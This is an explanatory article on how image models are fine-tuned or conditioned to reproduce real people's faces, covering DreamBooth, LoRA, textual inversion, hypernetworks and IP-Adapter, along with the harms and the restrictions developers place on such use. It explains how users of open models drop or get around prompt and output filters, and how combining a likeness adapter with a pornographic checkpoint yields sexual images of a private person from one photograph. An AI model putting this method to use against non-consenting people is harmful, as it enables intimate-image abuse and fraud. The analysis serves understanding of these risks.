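# Fine-tuning image models on real people's faces: how it works and how it can be restricted

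## Open image models and the limits developers place on real faces

A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model. Others release an open model by publishing the weights, so that anyone can download it, run it on their own computer and train it further. A user who trains an open model on a few photographs of one person can then generate new pictures of that person in any setting, whether or not the person agreed.

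The base model is the model as its developer released it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. Personalization means making a model depict one particular subject, either by fine-tuning it or by supplying a reference picture. A checkpoint is a complete set of weights that can generate images by itself. An adapter is a small add-on that works only with a checkpoint and changes what it generates. The most common adapter for faces is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores the change to the weights as pairs of small matrices. A likeness model is any checkpoint or adapter made to depict one identifiable real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied Civitai and Hugging Face, the two best-known sites that host such files for download.

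"Likeness" is harder to define. Courts have dealt with the question since at least 1858, when a French court ordered the seizure of unauthorized drawings of an actress on her deathbed. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, reviewed the case law and concluded that a picture is a likeness if it identifies someone well enough to leave viewers unsure whether it shows that person. Researchers who test models need a number, so they usually measure identity similarity, which is how close two faces are according to a face recognition network. The two standards can give different results. For example, a caricature that viewers easily recognize may get a low similarity score.

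### Uses and harms

Many uses of personalization are legitimate, such as when people make portraits of themselves. Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models, offers a virtual try-on tool that lets shoppers see themselves in clothes before buying. An actor can agree by contract to let a film production change the actor's age on screen or put the actor's face on a stunt double.

Satire is more contested, because the person depicted rarely consents and the joke depends on people recognizing them. Bariach and colleagues describe an Israeli case in which a coffee company's commercial featured an actor who resembled a rival's celebrity presenter. The court found no likeness, reasoning that the commercial was meant to ridicule the rival, not imitate the presenter. But Bariach and colleagues also list satirical images among those that can damage a reputation. OpenAI faced this difficulty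 in 2025, when it began to allow pictures of public figures in ChatGPT. An employee quoted by BGR called such cases tricky because news and satire blur into each other.

The most serious harm is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), real or synthetic. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US standards agency NIST, includes digital depictions of an identifiable person's body in its definition of NCII. Criminals also use fabricated pictures for blackmail and fraud, such as advertising dubious products with celebrities' faces. Fake political images have shown arrests of public figures that never happened. People shown in any of these pictures may also have to publicly deny something that never happened, or spend weeks asking websites to remove the images.

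Bariach and colleagues separate harms that begin when someone generates an image from harms that begin when someone distributes it. A fake arrest photograph misleads nobody until someone shares it, and a social network can then label or remove it. A sexual image of a coworker violates that person's privacy even if the maker never shows it to anyone, so measures at distribution come too late. Preventing harms of this second kind depends mainly on the model's design and the control exercised by whoever runs it.

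A technical safeguard also can't detect consent, which separates the good uses from the bad ones. Software can't determine from photographs alone whether they show an actor who signed a contract or a former partner who was never asked. Evidence of consent has to come from another source, as a document or a verified account.

### From noise to a picture

Most current image models descend from the diffusion model. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) described a version that generated high-quality pictures. It uses two processes. The forward process adds a little random noise to a real picture over many steps (1,000 in the paper) until only noise remains. It follows a fixed schedule and involves no learning. The reverse process uses a trained neural network to remove the noise step by step.

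During training, the computer repeatedly takes a picture from the training set, picks a step at random and mixes in the amount of noise that belongs to that step. The network estimates the noise in the mixture. The computer compares this estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. To generate a new picture, the user's computer starts from pure noise. At each step, it subtracts part of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, continuing until the last step.

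This procedure is slow on full-size pictures, and it gives the user no way to ask for anything in particular. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, addressed both problems. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and expands it again. Diffusion then takes place on the latent. They also added a text encoder, which converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors, and fed those vectors to the denoising network. The training objective is

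$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y)\big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training picture, $y$ is its caption, and $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the latent that the autoencoder's encoder $\mathcal{E}$ makes from the picture. The added noise $\epsilon$ is drawn from a normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and $t$ is the randomly chosen step. The noisy latent $z_t$ is a weighted sum of $\mathcal{E}(x)$ and $\epsilon$, with more weight on the noise as $t$ grows. The text encoder is $\tau_\theta$, the denoising network is $\epsilon_\theta$, and $\theta$ stands for their weights. The double bars with the exponent give the squared size of the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over pictures, captions, noise and steps to give the loss $L$, which training reduces.

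Text enters the denoising network through cross-attention layers. Each position in the latent produces a query, and each vector from the prompt produces a key and a value. The layer compares each query with all the keys and outputs an average of the values, weighted toward the best matches. This lets the words "red hat" affect the region above a face more than the background. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are part of the weights, so training changes them too.

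If many training captions pair a name with photographs of the same face, the network learns to produce that face's features in response to the vectors for that name, because doing so reduces its error. The association is spread across the weights, so there is no single entry for that person that a developer could delete. Concept erasure, the attempt to stop a trained model from depicting a named person or thing, therefore requires further training or direct editing of the weights.

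Zhang and Tang (2024), in *Text-to-Image Synthesis*, a survey that now covers work up to 2026, report that transformers have largely replaced the U-Net, the convolutional network that Rombach and colleagues used for denoising. Larger language and vision-language models now encode the prompts. Many systems also use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. Personalization has changed less. Training still means reducing a squared error on example pictures, and a user with the weights and some new pictures can resume it.

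### A company's service and a downloaded file

Hawkins and colleagues call a model closed when users can reach it only through a channel the developer controls, such as a website. OpenAI's image models are closed in this sense. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model checks each request against OpenAI's policies before generation starts. A monitoring model then examines the text, any uploaded picture and the finished image, and can stop the process at each point.

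OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how often the previous version's safety checks caught violations. Testers generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break the rules, and an automated grader judged 685 to be violations. The prompt check caught 77.2 percent of the 685, and the image check caught 87.3 percent. Together they caught 96.1 percent and missed 27 images. In a mode that reasons before it draws, the model produced violations less often, but the two checks together caught only 87.5 percent of them. The figures show how much a second check adds, but they are not a success rate for faces, because the prompts covered violence, hate and other categories as well as real people.

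All of this depends on OpenAI holding the model. An open model runs on the user's own hardware. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, a model card, puts the memory requirement at about 13 gigabytes, within the range of consumer graphics cards. The company has since released a newer open model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, also for people's own machines. It doesn't see the prompts or generated pictures on those machines. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it cannot withdraw every copy if someone finds a flaw after release.

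### Four places to restrict a face

A developer can apply limits to the training data, the weights, the prompt or the output. NIST also treats filtering training data, inputs and generated images as separate measures against synthetic NCII.

Developers can restrict the training data by leaving pictures out. OpenAI filters its data to reduce personal information. Black Forest Labs removes known child sexual abuse material and several categories of nude and pornographic pictures. This limits which bodies the model can render convincingly, but the company does not list ordinary photographs of people among the categories it removes.

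After the main training, Black Forest Labs fine-tunes its models in several rounds to suppress intimate imagery generated from text prompts or uploaded photographs. The company reports that this cut successful attacks by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier checkpoints, across nearly 4,000 test prompts. The evaluation did not test models that users had fine-tuned again or combined with a LoRA. The company expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power needed to get around them this way, which is plausible but unproven. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, however, reports that limited extra training can often undo the removal of unsafe knowledge from open models.

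A prompt filter checks what the user asks for, including any uploaded picture, and an output filter checks the result. On a hosted service, both run on the developer's computers. With a downloaded model, they are separate programs, and the model can generate images without them. *FLUX.2-dev*, the model card of a larger open model, describes how Black Forest Labs tries to keep the filters in use. The download includes filters, the license requires users to apply them or review images by hand, and the company may contact known deployers at random to verify that they comply. These checks could affect a business with a public website, but not someone who generates pictures alone at home, because the company doesn't know that person is using the model.

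Users who run an open model themselves can choose whether to keep its prompt and output filters. The developer's choice of training data and changes to the weights still affect the downloaded model, but users can alter the weights and supply the pictures the developer left out. The remaining limit is a legal one, the license. Black Forest Labs' *Responsible AI Development Policy* notes that the licenses of the company's most capable open models forbid misuse that violates privacy and biometric laws. To enforce a license, someone has to find the violator, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, lists misuse of open models as harder to trace as well as harder to prevent.

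### A person the model has never seen

If a schoolteacher has a few dozen photographs on social media, but none were in any training set, a user who types the teacher's full name into a base model will get a picture of a stranger, because the model has no face associated with that name.

A handful of stray photographs in the training data would probably not change that. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) compares how often people and art styles appear in training data with how well three models imitate them, and estimates that recognizable imitation begins at roughly 200 to 600 images. Newer models may need fewer. Developers could still try to keep the number of training images of each person below the threshold, which would help actors and politicians but not the teacher, who is already below it.

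A name filter does no better. It compares the prompt with a list of people, and a list that included every private citizen would also block all their namesakes. If the developer adds the teacher's name anyway, the filter blocks a prompt that, without fine-tuning, would have produced a stranger's face. Someone who fine-tunes the model on the teacher's photographs can choose any word to call up the face, so the prompt need not contain the name. With a reference picture, the prompt need not identify anyone. Some systems pass the picture through a face encoder, a network that turns a photograph of a face into numbers that condition the image model. FLUX.2 [dev] accepts reference pictures without extra training.

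Bariach and colleagues call a model "indexically sufficient" for a person if it can produce that person's likeness from what it already contains. A closed model may be sufficient for a film star, and its developer can then reasonably be held responsible for the result. An open model is not sufficient for a private person, such as a teacher, until someone adds a LoRA. An image-to-image system never needs to be sufficient, because the uploaded photograph supplies the likeness. The researchers argue that the duty to prevent harm should depend on when the likeness was introduced, which for the teacher is after the base model's release.

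An output filter on a hosted service could partly protect the teacher. A nudity filter blocks sexual pictures without having to identify the person in them, but it lets through a clothed picture made for a scam. To block the clothed picture, the service would have to recognize the teacher's face. That would require a biometric record of it, which many people would reasonably refuse to provide.

The photographs are the only part of this that the teacher can partly control. Posting fewer of them helps. A protective perturbation, a faint change to a photograph that is meant to spoil any model trained on it, might also help if it works and the teacher applies it before anyone saves a copy. There is little room for error, because many of the model makers whose descriptions Hawkins and colleagues read reported using as few as 20 pictures.

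## How DreamBooth and LoRA teach a model one person

Fine-tuning can teach an image model a schoolteacher's face from a handful of photographs, even if the base model draws a stranger when a user types the teacher's name. The methods differ mainly in how much of the model they change. Textual inversion adds one word to the vocabulary and leaves the weights unchanged. DreamBooth retrains the whole model. LoRA trains a small correction to the weights and saves it as a separate file, which users can share far more easily than a complete model.

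### Textual inversion

A text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table. Later steps use the vectors and not the spelling, so a user can give the model a new word by adding a suitable vector to the table. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) called this word $S_*$ and named the search for its vector "textual inversion".

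The search uses three to five pictures of the subject and neutral captions such as "a photo of $S_*$". The computer measures the same denoising error as in the base model's original training, but it adjusts only the vector:

$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y;v)\big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

The symbols mean the same as in the previous section's training objective, except that the latent $z$ now comes from one of the user's pictures and $\tau_\theta(y;v)$ is the encoding of the caption with the vector $v$ in place of $S_*$. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The result $v_*$ is the vector with the smallest average error.

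Because the weights are frozen, the new word can only produce what the model can already draw. Ordinary descriptions have the same limit. Gal and colleagues asked people to describe objects well enough for an artist to recreate them, and pictures generated from those descriptions missed details that the learned vector captured. The vector still tended to reproduce a subject's general character but get its exact shape wrong. Using two or three vectors instead of one did not clearly improve the resemblance, and it made the subject harder to place in new scenes.

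Gal and colleagues saw that personalization could help someone forge pictures of private individuals, but judged that their method did not preserve identity well enough for this to be a concern. That was reasonable for a method that learned one vector in a 2022 model, but it did not apply to DreamBooth, which another group was developing at the same time.

### DreamBooth step by step

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) also started from three to five casual pictures of a subject, but its training changed the model's weights. Every picture gets the same caption, such as "a [V] dog", which combines an identifier ([V]) with a class noun ("dog").

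The identifier should have as few existing associations in the model as possible. A common word such as "special" has associations that training would first have to undo. A random string of characters can have the same problem, because the encoder may split it into single letters, which also have strong associations. Ruiz and colleagues therefore searched the encoder's vocabulary for rare tokens and used the short pieces of text those tokens stand for.

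The class noun connects the subject to what the model has already learned. A model trained on many pictures of dogs can generate them running, sleeping or seen from behind. With "dog" in the caption, fine-tuning can build on that ability, and the model mainly has to learn from the new pictures how this dog differs from others.

DreamBooth then fine-tunes the model on the captioned pictures. Ruiz and colleagues got the closest resemblance when they trained all the layers, including those that respond to text, but this caused two problems. The first was language drift. Because the word "dog" always appeared with the same animal during training, the model gradually lost the ability to draw other dogs. The second was a loss of variety, as the model began to repeat the poses and viewpoints of the few training pictures.

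Their remedy was to make the model rehearse. Before fine-tuning starts, the unchanged base model generates a set of pictures from the plain prompt "a dog". Fine-tuning then reduces the error on both sets at once:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,\epsilon',\,t}\left[w_t\left\|\hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\epsilon,\;c)-x\right\|_2^2+\lambda\,w_{t'}\left\|\hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_{t'}x_{\mathrm{pr}}+\sigma_{t'}\epsilon',\;c_{\mathrm{pr}})-x_{\mathrm{pr}}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

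The first term trains the network on the subject. Here $x$ is one of the user's pictures and $c$ is the encoded caption "a [V] dog". The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much picture and how much noise $\epsilon$ go into the mixture at step $t$, and $\hat{x}_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the clean picture. The term grows with the squared difference between the estimate and the real picture, and $w_t$ sets how much each step counts. The formula in the previous section instead compared the network's estimate of the noise with the noise that was added. The two formulas are closely related, because anyone who knows the mixture and either the picture or the noise can calculate the other.

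The second term is the prior-preservation loss. It has the same form, but $x_{\mathrm{pr}}$ is one of the dog images that the base model generated before fine-tuning, so no outside pictures are needed, and $c_{\mathrm{pr}}$ is the encoded prompt "a dog". The noise $\epsilon'$ and the step $t'$ are sampled separately. This term penalizes the model for drifting away from how it generated dogs before fine-tuning. The number $\lambda$ sets the term's weight relative to learning the subject, and setting it to zero leaves only ordinary fine-tuning.

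### What the 2022 experiments measured

Ruiz and colleagues tested the method on 21 objects, such as backpacks and sunglasses, and nine pets, but no people. They wrote 25 prompts for each of the 30 subjects and generated four pictures per prompt, 3,000 in all.

The DreamBooth paper measured resemblance by passing generated and real pictures through DINO, a vision network trained without captions or labels. The score is the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. On Stable Diffusion, an open model, DreamBooth scored 0.668 and textual inversion scored 0.569. Real pictures of the same subject scored 0.774 against each other, so DreamBooth closed about half the gap between textual inversion and real pictures. On Imagen, a closed Google model, DreamBooth scored 0.696.

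The 72 people who compared pictures side by side saw a larger difference between the methods than the scores showed. They said DreamBooth reproduced the subject better in 68 percent of cases and textual inversion did in 22 percent, and were undecided in the rest. They said DreamBooth matched the prompt better in 81 percent of cases and textual inversion did in 12 percent. These judgments deserve more weight than the scores, since the correlation between DINO and human preference was only 0.32.

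Two further experiments each removed one part of the method. On five subjects, training with the correct class noun gave a DINO score of 0.744, compared with 0.454 for a wrong noun and 0.303 for no noun. When the team labeled a backpack as a "can", the model sometimes drew cylindrical backpacks. So the method depends heavily on the model's general knowledge of the class, even though it needs no knowledge of the particular subject.

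In the other experiment, the team trained models on 15 subjects with and without the prior-preservation loss. They measured how closely newly generated members of the class, such as random dogs, resembled the training subject. A high score is bad because it means the model makes other dogs look like the training dog. The loss lowered this score from 0.664 to 0.493 and made pictures of the subject slightly more varied. It also made those pictures resemble the subject slightly less, lowering the resemblance score from 0.712 to 0.684.

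Ruiz and colleagues also varied the number of training pictures, although for only two subjects. A corgi scored 0.798 with one picture and 0.876 with four, while a less common backpack rose from 0.494 to 0.604. A fifth picture didn't improve either score. The corgi scored higher with one picture than the backpack did with four, presumably because the model had been trained on far more pictures of dogs than of backpacks of that kind.

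The model still sometimes failed to draw an unusual setting, such as the surface of the moon. Sometimes the setting changed the subject, so that a backpack took on the color of the fabric beneath it. When a prompt resembled the original scene, the model tended to reproduce a training picture. More training does not fix this. *DreamTuner* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in fine-tuning methods generally, further training improves the resemblance but damages the model's ability to draw anything else.

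### When the subject is a face

The procedure is nearly the same for a person as for an object. The class noun becomes "person", and the base model generates images of random people for the prior-preservation loss. Small errors matter more, because a slight change to the eyes or jaw can make a face look like someone else's, while a backpack with a slightly misplaced pocket still looks like the same backpack. Language drift is also more visible, because bystanders in a picture may start to look like the person in the training photographs.

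DINO captures such differences poorly, so researchers measure identity similarity instead. *DiffLoRA* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared methods this way on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger open model. DreamBooth trained through a LoRA scored 39.6 on a scale where 100 would be a perfect match, and textual inversion scored 31.8. The two methods rank in the same order for objects and pets.

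The study also shows that identity similarity scores can differ from human judgments. Textual inversion scored slightly higher than PhotoMaker, a method designed for faces, which scored 30.9. But when people rated how faithfully the pictures showed the person, they gave PhotoMaker 3.79 and textual inversion only 2.24. Scores from different studies are even harder to compare, because each study chooses its own recognition network, photographs and prompts.

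The number of pictures also affects how well the model learns a person. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2024), DreamBooth with a LoRA reached an identity similarity of 0.69 with several pictures of a person and 0.43 with one. With one picture, the model produced either distorted copies of the photograph or random people, because it could not separate the features of the face from the lighting, angle and expression.

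Having only one photograph online gives a person weak protection, because a user can generate more pictures from it. Dravid and colleagues made the "several pictures" in the experiment from a single photograph with another image generator, and Wu and colleagues built their training data in much the same way. The number of someone's public photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether a user could make a likeness model of that person.

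The base model doesn't need to have seen the person before. In its original training, it learned how faces vary, how they look from the side and how light falls on them. The schoolteacher's photographs add a link between a word and one particular face. Ruiz and colleagues gave their model four frontal pictures of a cat, and it used what it had learned about cats in general to draw this one from behind, from above and from below. In the same way, a model trained on frontal portraits of the teacher can draw a convincing profile, although it would have no information about a scar that none of the photographs showed.

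This also explains why a few pictures are enough for fine-tuning, when *How Many Images Does It Take?* put the threshold for base models at roughly 200 to 600. When a developer trains a base model, one person's photographs are scattered among hundreds of millions of others and have different captions. Fine-tuning trains the model repeatedly on the same few photographs, each time with the same identifier.

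### LoRA: storing the change in two thin matrices

DreamBooth, as Ruiz and colleagues described it, produces a new checkpoint as large as the base model for every subject. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) had already solved the equivalent problem for language models, and its method works for any network built from large weight matrices, including image models.

Let $W_0$ be one such matrix in the base model, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of its entries. LoRA keeps $W_0$ frozen and adds a correction, which it writes as the product of two smaller matrices:

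$$W=W_0+\Delta W=W_0+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

The number $r$ is the rank. A matrix of rank 1 is a single column multiplied by a single row, and a matrix of rank 16 is a sum of 16 such products. $A$ reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output, so a low rank limits how many separate features of the input the correction can respond to.

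A matrix with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns has 9,437,184 entries, and full fine-tuning would have to store a new value for each. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ have 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 entries each, for a total of 98,304, or about 1 percent of the original. LoRA stores fewer values than full fine-tuning for this matrix at any rank below 1,536.

Training begins with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. Their product is zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. The computer has to store extra data for each weight that training adjusts, so keeping $W_0$ fixed saves memory. Hu and colleagues report that this cut the memory needed to train the language model GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

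Hu and colleagues hypothesized that a model which already has broad abilities needs only a low-rank change to take on a new task. In GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. The same seems to be true for faces. Dravid and colleagues used rank-1 adapters, and only on the query and value matrices of the attention layers. Each adapter contains 99,648 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is about 200 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs people post online.

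DreamBooth and LoRA can therefore be used together. DreamBooth determines the captions, the pictures and the error to reduce, and LoRA determines which numbers training may change. Most of the later studies combine them, as did the face experiments described above.

### One adapter, many checkpoints

LoRA files are small enough for people to keep and share many of them. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 complete adapted copies of GPT-3 would take up about 35 terabytes, whereas one copy with 100 LoRAs would take up 354 gigabytes. Similarly, a hobbyist can keep one image model and a large collection of LoRAs on a home computer. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) put the number of LoRAs in public repositories, for all purposes, in the hundreds of thousands.

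Loading an adapter adds $BA$ to the matching matrices of the checkpoint, and removing it subtracts $BA$ again. The user can make the adapter's effect stronger or weaker by multiplying the correction by a factor, as in $W_0+\alpha BA$. The user can also save the sum as an ordinary checkpoint, which runs as fast as the original and doesn't need the adapter file.

The adapter can be added to checkpoints other than the one it was trained on. Many shared checkpoints derive from the same few base models. They have the same layers and matrix sizes as the original, and their weights usually stay close enough to it for the adapter to keep its effect. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *HyperLoRA* when they tested several methods for reproducing faces. The methods were all trained on the original SDXL, but the researchers ran them on another developer's portrait version because its pictures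 looked better. They found that the methods carried over well enough, although they did not measure how much resemblance was lost. An adapter for one family of models does not fit another because the number and size of the matrices differ.

This compatibility undermines the limits that developers place on the training data. Suppose that a developer keeps nude pictures out of a base model. One user fine-tunes the model on pornography and publishes the new checkpoint. Another user, who knows nothing of the first, trains a LoRA on clothed photographs of the schoolteacher. Anyone who downloads both files can combine them:

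$$W=W_0+D+\alpha BA$$

Here $D$ is the change from the pornographic training and $BA$ is the change that encodes the teacher's face. The checkpoint alone cannot reproduce the teacher's face. The adapter might produce only clothed portraits when used with the original base model, and its maker may have wanted nothing else. The harmful ability appears when a third person loads the two together, on a computer that neither the developer nor the host can see. Testing either file alone would not reveal it.

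When $D$ and $BA$ are combined, each can interfere with the other because they alter some of the same matrices. The interference grows when users stack several adapters. Grävinghoff and colleagues still describe blending separately trained adapters as "heuristic and unstable". This instability does little to prevent misuse, because a user at home can generate many pictures and keep the few that succeed.

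### Identities as points in a space

If every likeness adapter is a list of numbers of the same length, a large collection of them can be studied as a dataset. To do this in their weights2weights project, Dravid and colleagues generated about 65,000 sets of ten pictures, each based on one photograph from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They trained a rank-1 LoRA on each set, always starting from the same checkpoint, and wrote each adapter as a vector $\theta$ of about 100,000 numbers.

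They then applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the resulting space, an adapter is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$\theta=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\beta_k w_k$$

All the adapters share the directions $w_k$, and the coefficients $\beta_k$ describe one identity. A random list of 100,000 numbers would almost certainly not depict anyone, but Dravid and colleagues showed in three ways that lists within this space usually do.

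First, they drew new coefficients at random, within the range found among the trained adapters. The resulting adapters depicted consistent, realistic people who were not copies of anyone in the collection, although they shared features such as a jawline with their nearest neighbors. Second, they looked for directions that correspond to visible traits, such as narrow eyes. Adding a multiple of such a direction to an adapter, $\theta+\alpha n$, changes the trait in every picture the adapter produces and leaves the rest of the face largely unchanged. For narrow eyes, identity similarity to the original person was 0.72, compared with 0.52 when they asked for the same trait in the prompt.

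The third test matters most for real people. The team took 100 random portraits from FFHQ, another collection of face photographs, and tried to turn each into an adapter. They adjusted only the coefficients $\beta_k$ rather than all 100,000 numbers, which kept the result within the space of plausible identities. This reached an identity similarity of 0.64 from one photograph, whereas ordinary DreamBooth training had reached 0.43 from one photograph and 0.69 from the larger synthetic sets. Restricting the search recovered most of the similarity lost by using a single photograph, because the space excludes solutions that fit the photograph without representing a face.

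Weights2weights also adds evidence that a person can be entirely new to the base model. The randomly drawn adapters are better evidence of this than the CelebA ones, because they depict people who don't exist and so can't have been in any training set, while the CelebA celebrities may well have been in the model's training data. The FFHQ portraits came without names, so the model could not have used a name to reproduce a face it had already learned. The space represents people poorly when their features were rare in the collection, and resemblance improved as the team added more adapters.

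Grävinghoff and colleagues returned to the same collection in 2026 and found that its 64,974 adapters correspond to only 9,256 distinct people. To test whether a learned, nonlinear description would work better than weighted sums, they trained an autoencoder that turns adapters into latents, much as Rombach and colleagues had done with pictures.

The latent brought little improvement in sampling new identities or editing traits. The direction for baldness worked about as well on the raw weights, which supports the view that traits correspond to linear directions in the weights. The latent helped more when the team added random noise. At a noise level of 0.75, relative to the natural spread of the data, most of the raw adapters no longer produced faces, while adapters disturbed by the same relative amount in the latent still produced recognizable people. The autoencoder could also handle adapters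 of rank 1 and rank 2 together, which methods that need vectors of equal length cannot do, but its copies were then less accurate.

The team worked only with synthetic faces, but they acknowledge that the method would extend to real ones if someone added the single-photograph step from weights2weights. They say an adapter of a real person should require that person's consent in advance. A later section discusses whether a host could use the same regularities to recognize likeness adapters by their weights.

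### Adapters without training

Weights2weights still has to search for each new person's coefficients. Several groups have replaced this search with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It takes a photograph and returns a finished LoRA.

Wu and colleagues built a diffusion model that starts from noise, as an image model does, but gradually uncovers a compressed set of adapter weights. To train it, they made 100,000 LoRAs. In the process they found that the largest weights in an adapter matter most for identity. Setting the small ones to zero hardly changed the pictures, while altering the large ones destroyed the resemblance.

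Li and colleagues used a design closer to weights2weights. For each matrix in the adapter, their system learns 128 fixed building blocks, and the photograph determines only how much of each to use. The network therefore has to predict about 140,000 numbers instead of 11.6 million. They also trained a separate part of the adapter on pictures with blurred faces, so that it would learn the clothing and background and leave the identity to the other part. The complete version reached an identity similarity of 0.678, about level with the best existing method they tested. If a user has several photographs, the system predicts one LoRA for each and averages them.

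Both designs compress the adapter before predicting it, which can lose detail. In *LoFA*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead predict the full matrices in two stages. They had found that adding a LoRA changes about 50 to 80 percent of the base model's weights by less than 2 percent, depending on the layer, so their network first predicts where the larger changes will fall and then uses that map to predict the values. It returns an adapter within seconds, while they say conventional LoRA training takes hours.

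| Study | DreamBooth with LoRA, trained for each person | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 39.6 (out of 100) | 43.3, predicted |
| Dravid and colleagues | 0.69 from several pictures, 0.43 from one | 0.64 from one picture, restricted search |

The table gives identity similarity, and its rows can't be compared with one another. In the test by Wu and colleagues, images made with the predicted adapter resembled the person more closely than images made with an adapter trained for that person alone. Hao and colleagues report results comparable to, and in many cases better than, those of individually trained LoRAs across several tasks that include faces. A likely reason is that a network trained on thousands of identities has learned what distinguishes a face from its surroundings, whereas an adapter trained on a few pictures tends to memorize them. But each group trained the adapters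 it compared against, and an experienced user who adjusts the settings for each person might get better results.

Prediction shifts the work from the individual user to whoever builds the hypernetwork, who has to train it only once. Li and colleagues trained theirs on 4.4 million portraits, using 16 data-center graphics cards for about ten days. If the builder keeps the hypernetwork on a company's servers, the company can check requests and refuse them. If the builder releases it, a user can make a LoRA of the schoolteacher from one photograph in a few seconds. The result is still an ordinary LoRA, which users can share and load into other checkpoints.

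## How IP-Adapter and image editors copy a face without new training

Fine-tuning and hypernetworks both produce new weights for each person. A user can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model a photograph along with the prompt. The schoolteacher's face is then an input, like the words "on a beach", and the model does not retain it afterward. Adapters such as IP-Adapter add this ability to text-to-image models, and newer image editors have it built in.

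### IP-Adapter: a separate path for pictures

The simplest way to give a text-to-image model a picture is to convert the picture into vectors like those the text encoder produces and append them to the prompt. Several adapters did this, but Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, found that the results followed the reference picture only loosely. They attributed this to the cross-attention layers, where the matrices that produce keys and values were trained on text and so lose some of the picture's detail. IP-Adapter adds separate key and value matrices for the picture.

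The reference picture first goes through the image encoder of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. The encoder's weights stay fixed, and it returns one vector that summarizes the picture's content and style. A small projection network turns this vector into four tokens, each the same length as a text token's vector. The tokens then enter the denoising network through new cross-attention layers, one beside each existing layer. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model Ye and colleagues used, has 16 of them. At each one, the network adds the two outputs:

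$$Z^{\mathrm{new}}=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V+\lambda\,\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q(K')^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V'$$

The first term is the original text attention. Its queries $Q=ZW_q$ come from $Z$, the features of the unfinished picture, and its keys $K=c_tW_k$ and values $V=c_tW_v$ come from the text tokens $c_t$. The second term uses the same queries, but its keys $K'=c_iW'_k$ and values $V'=c_iW'_v$ come from the four image tokens $c_i$. The softmax turns the scores for how well a query matches each key into positive weights that add up to 1. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query, keeps them from getting too large.

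The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the photograph affects the result. At zero, the second term disappears and the original model remains. A user can lower $\lambda$ to let the prompt change more of the picture, without retraining.

Training adjusts only the projection network and the new matrices $W'_k$ and $W'_v$, which together contain about 22 million numbers. Ye and colleagues trained them once, on about 10 million captioned pictures, using one machine with eight graphics cards. The trained adapter accepts any picture, so a user can switch from the teacher's face to a neighbor's by supplying a different photograph.

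Like a LoRA, the adapter works with other checkpoints derived from the same base model. Ye and colleagues tried it on three checkpoints that other people had fine-tuned, and the images took on each checkpoint's style. Someone could therefore use it with a pornographic checkpoint and a clothed photograph to make sexual images of a person, without a LoRA of that person.

In a test on 5,000 photographs, the CLIP embeddings of IP-Adapter's pictures had an average similarity of 0.828 to those of the reference photographs. The best of the other adapters scored 0.736, and a version of Stable Diffusion fully retrained to accept pictures scored 0.810. But CLIP embeddings mostly encode content and style, so these scores are weak evidence of whether a face belongs to the right person. Ye and colleagues acknowledged that IP-Adapter could not reproduce a particular subject as consistently as textual inversion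 or DreamBooth.

### Replacing the picture's summary with a face's

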